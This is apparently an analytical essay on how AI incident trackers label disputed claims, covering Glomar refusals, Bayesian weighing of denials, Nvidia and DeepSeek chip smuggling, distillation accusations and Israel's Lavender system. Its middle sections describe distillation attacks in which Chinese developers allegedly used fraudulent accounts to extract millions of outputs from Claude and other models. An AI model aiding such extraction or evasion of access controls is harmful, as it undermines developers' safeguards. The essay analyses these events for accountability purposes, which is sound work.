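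The published reasoning is useful because a reader can disagree with a particular step. But most readers would want to know whether Megaspeed sent chips to China, and "hazard" means that harm could follow. The label would have been just as apt if investigators had already proved the shipments, and it doesn't show how good the evidence was. The AI Incident Database has a similar category, the "issue", for harm that has not yet occurred or come to light, and in 2024 its editors planned to align this category with the OECD's hazards. Under its current scope rules, though, the database would probably exclude Megaspeed.

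MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify records from the AI Incident Database. The model assigns each incident to a category of risk, records whether a person or an AI system caused it and whether the cause was intentional, and rates the severity of the harm. It can sort far more records than a few volunteers could. But the severity rating measures how bad the harm would be if the report were accurate. An allegation of a fatal accident can therefore score higher than a proven case of minor fraud, and a chart that adds up the scores won't show which harms were proven.

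MIT's tracker also can't corroborate the database it takes its records from, because a claim that appears in both comes from a single entry.

### How well the rules work

Rules make labels consistent only if people agree on how to apply them. Words such as "credible" and "reasonable grounds" leave plenty of room for judgment, and Atherton and McGregor describe their rules as defaults that editors may depart from. Using a language model doesn't solve this problem, because it can apply the same questionable reading of a rule to every article.

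Paeth and colleagues conclude that uncertainty in incident records is unavoidable, and some of the database's users have reintroduced judgments of likelihood. In one scheme for classifying the technical causes of incidents, analysts separate what is known from what is likely or only possible, because public reports rarely contain enough technical detail to show why a system failed. Analysts had applied the scheme to 188 incidents by the time of the paper.

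Courts can compel evidence that journalists can't get, but many important claims never reach them. The US military is unlikely to face a criminal trial over whether it used Claude in a raid. Chip smuggling does lead to prosecutions, including the case against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, but American prosecutors can do little about a buyer who stays in China. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how hard it can be to prosecute Chinese companies. Companies in the Pangang group, a Chinese state-owned steelmaker, spent years disputing whether prosecutors had properly served them with a summons. The government finally dropped the charges and cannot bring them again. The label "indicted" had been accurate for well over a decade, but no jury had tested the evidence against the companies.

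Like "unproven", the word "alleged" is too broad, since it covers accusations made in an anonymous post as well as those in a grand jury indictment. A settlement can also make the label permanent. The database's rule is reasonable because an innocent company may settle to avoid the cost of a trial. But if documents from the lawsuit all but prove the accusation, "alleged" becomes misleading, and the company has in effect paid to keep that label.

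The Ding and DeepSeek cases show how far a label set by fixed rules can differ from the evidence. From 29 January to 20 August 2026, an editor following the database's wording rules would have stated as a court finding that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, although the judge later ruled that no reasonable jury could have found this proved. In November, after Unemployment Labs had shown that DeepSeek almost certainly had access to Blackwell chips, the editor would still have written "reportedly", because no court or regulator had made a finding and DeepSeek had not admitted it.

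The guide's advice to name the adjudicating body reduces the damage in the first case. "A jury found" is more accurate than "convicted" alone, and readers will be less surprised if a judge disagrees. An editor can also record the formal stage and the state of the evidence in separate fields. For Ding, the first field would read "espionage: acquitted by the trial judge on 20 August 2026, after a jury had convicted", with a link to the ruling. For DeepSeek, it would read "no proceedings known", and the second field would describe the analysis of the model's weights. Readers who distrust the editor can still rely on the first field, because filling it in requires no opinion from the editor.

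## How much a denial or a refusal to comment should count

If a claim stays "reported" until there is an admission or a ruling, the claims about Claude in the Maduro raid and about DeepSeek's chips could keep that label indefinitely, because the Pentagon and DeepSeek have not answered them. An editor who wants a more informative label has to decide whether refusals to comment and denials count as evidence.

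Each of the four traditions treats silence differently. An intelligence analyst can treat a refusal like any other evidence and ask how often this speaker refuses when a claim is true and when it is false. A military grader can give a denial a letter and a number, but the Admiralty code grades reports, so it has no grade for silence. Journalists print the reply, or note that none came, and mostly leave readers to weigh it. Criminal courts protect silence the most. American prosecutors may not ask a jury to treat a defendant's refusal to testify as a sign of guilt, although juries in civil cases may count a refusal against the person who refuses. The criminal rule protects people from unjust punishment, and silence can still be evidence, so an editor who punishes nobody has less reason to adopt the rule.

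### The Glomar case

In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific. The CIA arranged for the billionaire Howard Hughes to build a ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, supposedly to collect minerals from the ocean floor, and in 1974 the ship began trying to raise the wreck. The press exposed the operation in February 1975, according to *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide by the Office of Government Information Services, the US National Archives office that mediates disputes over requests for government records.

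A journalist, Harriet Ann Phillippi, then used the Freedom of Information Act to request the CIA's records of its attempts to persuade news organisations not to publish. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, because either answer would show whether it was connected with the ship. A Boston railroad had used the same phrase in 1911 to avoid discussing its plans, and Ford had used it in 1916 to avoid discussing its prices, but no government agency had used it before to answer a request for records.

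The D.C. Circuit's *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976) compares refusing to confirm or deny that records exist to withholding a document that contains only "yes" or "no". Phillippi did not dispute that the government could sometimes do this. The court reversed a judgment for the CIA, but only because the agency should first have justified its refusal in public, in as much detail as possible, so that she could challenge the reasons before a judge looked at secret evidence. Unredacted (2012), a blog about government secrecy, makes the common mistake of reporting that the court upheld the CIA's position.

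The refusal ended in May 1977, when the new Carter administration acknowledged the CIA's role, according to a later ruling in the case reproduced by vLex. Doubts about the ship continued, and Bennett (2024) recounts that an appeals court wondered in 1981 whether it had been built for some "still-secret third function".

This history doesn't show that agencies refuse to comment when a claim is true, because famous refusals are a biased sample. If the claim was true, documents confirming it may come out later and draw attention to the refusal, but no such documents exist for a false claim.

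### Why the refusal must cover false claims too

Suppose one of the ten members of a protest group is an undercover officer, and the group asks the police about each member. If the police deny it for nine and refuse to comment on the tenth, they expose the officer. To protect the officer without lying, they have to refuse to comment on all ten, which leaves the other nine under suspicion.

The same logic applies to records. ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA* explains that whether the government has certain documents can itself be something it is entitled to keep secret. Agencies that give a Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies that records exist, ordinarily don't search for them, according to the Office of Government Information Services, so the response usually can't depend on what is in the files. The CIA publishes a list of ten subjects on which it will always refuse to answer,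 including its covert relationships and its budget, so a requester can check whether a refusal was automatic.

An agency may reply that it found nothing in its unclassified files but decline to confirm or deny anything about its classified ones. A reader who stops after the first half will mistake the reply for a denial.

British governments also neither confirm nor deny claims about intelligence matters, a policy known as NCND, and have long declined to comment on special forces. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public authority must normally tell a requester whether it holds the information, but exemptions can allow it to refuse to say. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, advises authorities to use this refusal consistently, whether or not they hold the information. In a 2014 Court of Appeal case brought by two men who alleged British collusion in their detention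 in Somaliland, Lord Justice Maurice Kay wrote that NCND is not a legal principle and that judges need not accept it merely because the government invokes it.

In the United States, an agency generally can't refuse to confirm or deny information it has already officially acknowledged. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013), published by a privacy group, contrasts two rulings. The CIA had to respond to a request about drone strikes because it had acknowledged having such documents. The National Security Agency did not have to respond about its reported partnership with Google, although the press had covered it widely. Leaks and remarks by officials who lack authority to speak for the agency don't count as acknowledgment.

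Courts designed the "official acknowledgment" test to decide when a government may no longer keep silent, not whether a claim is true. A leak from six well-placed officials would not meet it but could still be excellent evidence, so an editor who waits for official acknowledgment is using a standard meant for another purpose.

### The arithmetic of silence and denial

Bayes' rule applies to a reply as it does to any other evidence. The figures below are illustrative, and each row starts from even odds.

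| Reply | Given if the claim is true | Given if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agency that always refuses declines to comment | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| An agency that denies one false claim in ten declines to comment | 100% | 90% | 1.11 | 53% |
| A firm that chooses when to refuse declines to comment | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| An accused party denies the claim | 90% | 98% | 0.92 | 48% |
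| The same accused party does not deny it | 10% | 2% | 5 | 83% |

A denial hardly changes the probability of guilt because guilty parties deny nearly as often as innocent ones. If 90 per cent of guilty parties and 98 per cent of innocent ones would deny an accusation, a denial multiplies the odds of guilt by 90 ÷ 98, or about 0.92. Starting from even odds, that lowers the probability of guilt from 50 to about 48 per cent.

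The last row follows from the one above it. A party that almost always denies accusations reveals a lot when it doesn't deny one. Editors who give little weight to routine denials should therefore still notice when a denial is missing, provided the reporter gave the accused enough time to respond.

Nobody publishes percentages like these for real firms. A tracker could estimate them by recording how a company responded to past claims that were later resolved, but the sample would be small and would leave out unresolved claims. The estimates would also go out of date if companies noticed how editors were using them. If editors treated every "no comment" from a chipmaker as near-confirmation, chipmakers would have a reason to issue vague denials instead, and readers would learn less.

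For the claim about the Maduro raid, Anthropic's blanket refusal to comment and the Pentagon's probably belong in the first or second row, since the Pentagon has an obvious reason to say nothing about classified tools whether or not the claim is true. The refusals should leave the probability about where it was based on the other evidence.

### Nvidia's reply on DeepSeek, word by word

In December 2025, Nvidia replied to The Information's story about DeepSeek in two sentences, which Tom's Hardware printed in full. The first begins "We haven't seen", so finding the chips in China would not prove it false.

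Denying "any substantiation" is weaker than denying "any evidence", because a company can hear rumours, or take a call from a reporter with six sources, and still maintain that nobody has substantiated the story. "Or received tips" is the most informative phrase in Nvidia's reply, because even a weak tip would contradict it. Anyone who had warned the company about these data centres could prove the reply wrong by producing the email.

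Nvidia's statement about what it had not seen was also narrow, since it covers only the "phantom datacenters" method. It would still be true if smugglers had emptied a data centre that a customer had built for honest use, if an employee of a server maker had taken part in the scheme, or if DeepSeek had rented the chips abroad.

In the second sentence, "seems far-fetched" is an unexplained judgment of likelihood by a company with a financial interest in the answer. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’* points out that American prosecutors had recently exposed a smuggling case involving more than $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Smuggling was therefore well established, and only the method in The Information's story was unusual. "We pursue any tip we receive" leaves open whether Nvidia looked for diversion when it had no tip.

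How much "We haven't seen" should count against a claim depends on how likely the firm was to notice. If the claim is false, an honest firm will report that it has seen nothing. If the claim is true, it will report this only if it failed to notice. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 minus the chance that the firm would have noticed. From even odds, a 20 per cent chance of noticing lowers the probability that the claim is true to 44 per cent, while a 90 per cent chance lowers it to 9 per cent.

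Nvidia's chance of seeing evidence of the smuggling was probably nearer the low figure. According to The Information's sources, the smugglers dismantled the data centres after the server makers' inspectors had visited. The Decoder, citing Reuters, noted that Nvidia was still developing a feature to locate its chips. If the story was true, Nvidia would most likely have seen nothing, just as it would if the story was false.

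One reason to raise the figure a little is that Nvidia seems to have known DeepSeek better than a supplier usually knows a distant buyer. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, wrote in January 2026 that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support for an earlier model. That work involved the older H800 chips.

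### Huang's broader statement in May 2025

Seven months before the DeepSeek story, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had gone much further. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he told Bloomberg in Taipei (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). Huang said that no evidence existed, which is a stronger claim than the headline's, that he saw none. His statement would be false if anyone had evidence, and Singapore was already investigating chip shipments at the time.

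Huang gave reasons, which the December reply did not. He said the Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack, and that customers who want to keep buying Nvidia's products monitor themselves. Outsiders can check the first reason. It is a fair point about rack-sized systems but does not apply to smaller servers, and The Information's sources said smugglers preferred eight-chip servers because they are easier to move. The second reason relies on trusting the customers, whose conduct was in question.

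### What officials said about DeepSeek in 2026

When a senior Trump administration official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia declined to comment. The Commerce Department and DeepSeek did not immediately respond. The Chinese embassy objected to "expansive use of export controls" without addressing the chips, according to the copy of the story in Deccan Herald.

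Nvidia first issued a statement and later refused to comment, but that change is only slight evidence against the company. It was then waiting to ship H200 chips to China under a policy the administration controlled, so it had good reason not to contradict an administration official, whatever it knew. The embassy's reply is even weaker evidence, since it would have fitted almost any accusation about chips.

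The official also said the US government expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. In November, Unemployment Labs found traces of Blackwell hardware in the published weights of both versions of DeepSeek-V4, so DeepSeek either never tried to remove them or missed some. The official was right that DeepSeek used American chips, at least to create the model's starting values.

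Statements by other officials made it less certain that Chinese companies with the chips had smuggled them. According to *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026), officials worried in June that a gap in the rules had let Chinese companies acquire the chips through overseas subsidiaries. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, its chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

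Traces in the weights of the larger version of V4 match the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia sells mainly in the heavy rack systems that smugglers reportedly avoided. That makes access to chips abroad somewhat more plausible for the larger model, though it doesn't rule out smuggling.

Government inaction is also a form of silence. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House held back from the blacklisting to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. If so, DeepSeek's absence from the blacklist is weak evidence about its conduct.

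Nvidia's December 2025 statement may still be true, because nobody has publicly shown that the phantom data centres existed. Outlets that reported it as a denial that DeepSeek had the chips now appear to have caught Nvidia in a falsehood, but the company had never addressed whether DeepSeek had them.

### Huang under oath

*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the senators on 3 December 2026 he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". People rarely admit something against their own interest unless they believe it. But Huang named no buyer, and prosecutors had already established that smuggling happened, so his admission adds little support to the claim about DeepSeek.

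Some coverage exaggerated Jensen Huang's testimony by treating his failure to deny chip smuggling as an admission. Two days after House members questioned him, Bloomberg reported from the transcript that he had seen reports of smuggling and "did not deny it". *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026) turned this into an admission of sales in its headline, and claimed in its first sentence that Huang had admitted that Nvidia itself did the smuggling.

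Huang's remaining denials were about belief. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that he told House members that Megaspeed, the Singapore-based buyer, had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge". Mollman reports that Huang said in the Senate that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. To prove the Senate statement false, an investigator would need to know what Nvidia believed about the customer and what Huang believed about Nvidia.

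Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called this "willful blindness". He has a point about incentives, since a company that never looks can truthfully say it has seen nothing. *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced a new national security team only on 30 November, which suggests that it had looked less hard before. Huang also said the company had now deployed technology to help locate its chips. A future "we haven't seen any" will deserve more weight if Nvidia publishes how many chips this technology covers.

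The House committees counted 138 times that Huang said "I do not recall" and 122 that he said "I don't know", according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The committees also chose the questions, and an honest witness asked 260 things he didn't know or remember would produce the same totals. To decide how much the totals should count, an editor would have to look through the transcript for questions that a chief executive should have been able to answer.

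### Why not discount every denial?

An editor who has read this far might decide to ignore denials altogether. There are two good arguments against that.

A specific denial that others can check is risky to make falsely. Suppose a reseller accused of shipping chips to China publishes their serial numbers and invites inspectors to the warehouse. A guilty reseller might do that 5 per cent of the time and an innocent one 60 per cent. Those invented figures give a likelihood ratio of about 0.08, which lowers a 50 per cent probability of guilt to about 8 per cent. Lying is also riskier under oath or in a formal statement to investors, although less so when the speaker adds "to the best of my knowledge". Loose public remarks can cause trouble later too. Huang had to answer "It was not a lie" when Senator Elizabeth Warren confronted him with his earlier assurances.

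The other argument is about fairness. If denials never count, accusations can raise a claim's probability but nothing the accused says can lower it. An innocent company would then gain nothing by being open, so it would have good reason to say as little as a guilty one. Accusers can be careless or malicious, and in the first hours after publication the accused may be the only party outside the newsroom who can point out a mistake.

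Both arguments support giving a denial credit for what it exposes to checking, not for how indignant it sounds. Some innocent parties can't earn that credit because a classified contract or a customer's confidentiality keeps them from opening their records. A ratio of 1 is fair to them because it adds no penalty for silence. An editor should not treat the missing evidence as suspicious.

### Telling a strong denial from a weak one

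The underlying question is whether the speaker would have made the same statement if the claim were true. Five narrower questions help to answer it:

1. Does the statement contradict the claim itself, or only one version of it?
2. Could the speaker have known, and had the speaker looked?
3. Does it contain something that an outsider could check?
4. What would the speaker lose if it proved false?
5. Does this speaker deny nearly everything?

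Nvidia's December reply does badly on the first two. It does slightly better on the third because of the phrase about tips. Huang's remark of May 2025 contradicted the claim of diversion outright, but he did not show that anyone had looked. A tracker should also keep close to the speaker's own words and date them. For the claim that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips, the line about Nvidia could read:

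In December 2025 Nvidia called one alleged smuggling method far-fetched and said it had seen no substantiation of it and received no tips about it. It did not say whether DeepSeek had Blackwell chips. In February 2026 it declined to comment.

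## Whether one label can cover a claim with several parts

Some outlets reported Nvidia's remark about one smuggling method as a denial that DeepSeek had the chips at all. They treated a *compound claim*, one whose parts can be true or false separately, as a single claim. One label can cover a compound claim if the evidence for every part is about equally good and everyone agrees on what to call the events. Neither condition holds in the dispute over *distillation*, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. American developers and officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. The two sides disagree more about whether this was theft than about what happened.

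### How the charge grew

In a letter to members of the House China committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI mentioned evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026). This claim concerns attempts by one company. According to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026), Google reported an attack that month involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

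In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax, and described its confidence in the attribution as "high". It also said that the rapid advances of Chinese developers depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The statement makes claims about what happened, who did it, on what scale and with what effect, but the stated confidence applies only to who did it.

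On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memorandum about "industrial-scale campaigns" by "foreign entities, principally based in China". It named no company. Press accounts soon went beyond the memorandum. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* attributes the campaigns to "China-backed actors", which implies state support. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) blames the country itself and says foreign entities are "cracking into" American networks, although distillation involves putting questions to a model and keeping the answers. A State Department cable did name DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, as Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* reports.

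The most detailed version came on 8 September in a joint advisory by the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They listed the American models each had targeted since late 2024 and put the total at billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, and said it had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness".

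### What the Chinese ministries denied

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the allegations were groundless and had no legal basis (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. The foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" (ABC News, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

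These answers apply to different parts of the charge. Calling distillation "common practice" comes close to conceding that Chinese companies do it, while objecting to the word "attack". Citing "self-reliance" disputes that distillation explains Chinese progress. Calling the charge "groundless" could deny any part of it or all of it. Stan (2026) points out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry did not address any of the claims about particular companies.

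None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. DeepSeek had earlier said that it trained its V3 model on text collected from the web and had not intentionally used data generated by OpenAI's models. That denial is specific, but it covers only V3 and OpenAI, and the word "intentionally" means it doesn't rule out OpenAI text that other people had posted online.

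The ministry's point that others do the same has some support. In July it said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, also says in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese ones. He quotes Elon Musk's testimony in a lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Musk answered "Partly" when asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

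But Nvidia distilled from open-weight models, which their developers had published for anyone to download, while the American complaint is about models that customers can use only under a contract. Both governments can therefore be right about how common distillation is, and it would still be unclear whether these six companies broke their contracts.

### Distillation, abuse or theft

Part of the dispute is over the word "distillation". In the original technical sense, from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, a student model learns to match the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible answer. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal those probabilities, so Lambert, writing in Interconnects, calls the current practice training on "synthetic data". The blogger addxorrol (2026) refuses to use "distillation" outside a narrow sense. Lambert wants to call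 what the accused companies did "jailbreaking or abuse", so that people don't blame a standard research method for the misuse of accounts.

"Theft" is harder to defend. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for a legal research institute, goes through the kinds of property that a distiller might have stolen:

- Copyright doesn't fit, because a distiller never sees the model's code, and an AI system can't be the author of its answers.
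- Patents don't fit either, because a distiller doesn't copy a patented method merely by reading answers.
- A trade secret must be secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. The argument would be stronger if distillers had obtained complete hidden reasoning, but Sokhansanj saw no evidence of that in July.

Breaking the terms of service is a breach of contract, but in the United States it is usually not a crime by itself. Using false identities to get around a ban might be. Sokhansanj therefore thinks any illegality probably lies in how the companies got access, not in the training. This is one lawyer's reading of untested law, and a court could disagree. The Justice Department's case against Linwei Ding was different because it involved an employee who copied confidential files.

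Journalists and trackers described the government's accusations in different words. CyberScoop's report on the advisory said the government was accusing the companies of an effort to "illegally distill" American models. Reuters reported in November that distillation is not illegal. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, a tracker entry on the April memo, refers to "what it characterises as" industrial-scale campaigns, attributing the description to the White House. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice to water utilities, keeps the word "allege".

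The OECD's automated monitor did worst. The machine-written summary in *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026) first says that American agencies "have accused" the companies, but its next sentence begins "This industrial-scale theft violates intellectual property rights". The monitor then classed the event as an incident, meaning that harm has occurred, partly because several agencies had described it as large and aggressive. The number of agencies is weak evidence for the facts, since all three signed the same document, and no evidence for the legal conclusion.

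Two people could agree on every entry in Anthropic's logs and still disagree about whether the event was "theft", so the logs would not be evidence either way on that question (a likelihood ratio of 1). An editor can describe the event with a neutral verb ("collected", "trained on"), report who calls it theft, and leave that word out of the claim that receives the label.

### The parts of the charge

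With the disputed word set aside, the charge still contains at least six claims. The last column gives a reasonable reading of the public evidence in ICD 203 terms, though another editor might rate a row one band higher or lower.

| Part of the charge | Public evidence | Reply | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers trained models on American outputs | Their own published papers | "Common practice" | Almost certain |
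| These six companies collected such outputs | Anthropic's attribution of three; the agencies' list of six; a paper by Alibaba researchers | No company has answered the advisory | Very likely for four; likely for StepFun and Z.AI |
| They did so on an industrial scale | Anthropic's count of its own traffic; the agencies' totals | None on the figures | Likely |
| They broke the terms of use | The terms themselves | "No legal basis", which answers a charge of illegality | Almost certain for Claude, if the companies collected its outputs |
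| The Chinese government knew | An inference by the agencies | "Unfounded" | "Likely", according to the agencies |
| Distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress | The opinion of one unnamed official | Two unnamed people disagree; the foreign ministry credits self-reliance | Possible, but nobody has measured it |

The best evidence that outputs were collected comes from Chinese sources. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and built a set of 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These accounts are credible because the researchers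 had little reason to accuse themselves falsely in their own papers.

**That these companies did it.** The Alibaba paper dates from April 2025, and the agencies accuse Alibaba of distilling Claude and GPT-5 late that year, so the paper makes the accusation more probable but doesn't prove it. Anthropic and the agencies both accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but the agencies probably relied on Anthropic for some of their account. Anthropic's February statement said MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and the advisory includes the same detail, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table rates StepFun and Z.AI lower because Anthropic's statement did not name them. Blaming DeepSeek as a whole may also be too broad. Anthropic said it traced accounts to specific researchers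 there, and Lambert suspects a small team acted without most of the company knowing.

On scale, Anthropic can count exchanges exactly, but the total depends on which accounts it assigned to which company, and no outsider has checked those assignments. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and used the statement to argue for export controls. "Industrial-scale" has no defined threshold. It fits MiniMax's 13 million exchanges better than DeepSeek's 150,000, which are about 1 per cent of the total, yet the agencies applied it to all six companies.

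The claim that a laboratory broke the terms of use needs little evidence of its own if the model was Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory that used it for training almost certainly broke the rules. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of outputs to build competing models but allow exceptions, so an editor would need to know the purpose of each project.

**The government's knowledge.** In ICD 203, "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, but the joint advisory may not follow that scale because CISA is not an intelligence agency. SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence and offered government awareness as an inference. The claim of awareness also has several parts. Officials in Beijing certainly know that Chinese companies distil, since government documents encourage it to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. According to Reuters, those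 documents don't instruct companies to distil American models. Whether officials knew that particular companies were breaking American terms is a separate question, and only that knowledge would embarrass Beijing.

Accusers have made three different claims about how much distillation contributed to Chinese models' progress. Anthropic made the mildest, attributing the progress to distillation "in significant part." The agencies' word "core" describes distillation's role in the companies' strategy, which may not have worked. An unnamed American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers replied that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

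Lambert, who has made the most careful public estimate, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Moonshot and MiniMax would then have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. A comparable dataset for Olmo 3, an American open model that Lambert worked on, had 20 billion. DeepSeek's share would have had a negligible effect. Lambert concluded in February that distillation was not "a crucial factor" in the companies' abilities at this later stage of training. The estimate covers only the traffic Anthropic found, and the agencies have since described far more. Sokhansanj adds that DeepSeek made the fewest exchanges of the three and is still among China's strongest developers.

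An editor who asked only whether "DeepSeek distilled American models" would also miss a problem with the dates. According to SecureWorld's summary, the agencies say that distillation fed DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and they list Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among its targets. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before either American model came out. The charge could still be right about later updates with the same names, or about the older GPT-4 variants on the list. But DeepSeek can't have used Claude 3.7 or GPT-5 to train the original V3, whose famously low training cost of $5.6 million the agencies call misleading.

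### The arithmetic of compound claims

The probability that a whole claim is true is the probability of its first part, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose an analyst reduces the charge to three parts and gives each a probability (the figures here are invented). It is 95 per cent likely that the companies collected American outputs against the terms of use. If they did, it is 80 per cent likely that the Chinese government knew. If both are true, it is 50 per cent likely that distillation was the main cause of Chinese progress. The probability that the whole charge is true is then 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.38, or 38 per cent.

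In ICD 203 terms, the first part of the claim is "almost certain" or "very likely", and the whole claim is "unlikely". Either label alone would mislead readers, because "unlikely" would make them doubt the collection and "very likely" would make them believe in the government's role and the effect on Chinese progress.

On the same figures, a denial can be correct and still mislead. The charge as a whole has a 62 per cent chance of being false, but 57 of those 62 percentage points cover cases where the companies did collect the outputs and another part of the charge is false. So if Beijing is right that the charge as a whole is false, there is still a 92 per cent chance (57 ÷ 62) that the collection took place.

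The percentages must be conditional, as they are here. If an analyst had estimated each part separately at 95, 80 and 50 per cent, the probability of the whole claim could be anywhere from 25 to 50 per cent, depending on how often the parts are true together. It reaches 50 if the third part is never true without the other two. Multiplying the separate estimates would assume that the parts are independent, which they seldom are. For example, a government is more likely to know about large campaigns than small ones.

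Evidence also has to be applied to the part of the claim it bears on. The papers Reuters found strongly support the claim that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, but they provide little evidence about the government's knowledge of any breach. An analyst who used one large likelihood ratio to raise the probability of the whole charge would be treating evidence for its strongest part as evidence for its weakest.

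### Lavender

The same problem arises in military cases, where one label may cover both a machine and how soldiers used it. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system the army used in Gaza. The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that the army let officers act on its output with little checking, about 20 seconds per target in one account, even though commanders knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. Two of them said the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

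The army replied in a statement in the *Guardian* that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and that it did not carry out strikes when it expected excessive civilian harm.

An editor who marked the whole report "disputed" would hide how the statements meet:

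- *Lavender existed and held information about suspected militants.* Both sides agree.
- *It picked out people as suspected militants.* The army denies this outright. A week after the report, the *Guardian* described a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli intelligence unit's AI centre explained how a tool found unknown militants from their resemblance to known ones. The lecture concerned fighting in 2021, so it shows that the army had such a method, not that Lavender used it.
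- *Officers barely checked its output.* The army answered with its rules, and the officers had described its practice. Both statements can be true.
- *Commanders accepted a fixed number of civilian deaths.* The army's reply contradicts this in substance, and the claim rests on two people, not six.

The dispute over "database" and "AI system" resembles the one over "distillation" and "theft". A database that also scored people could be called either. The name matters less than whether the output led officers to attack someone they would otherwise have left alone. The third part of the claim comes closest to addressing that question.

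### Kargu-2

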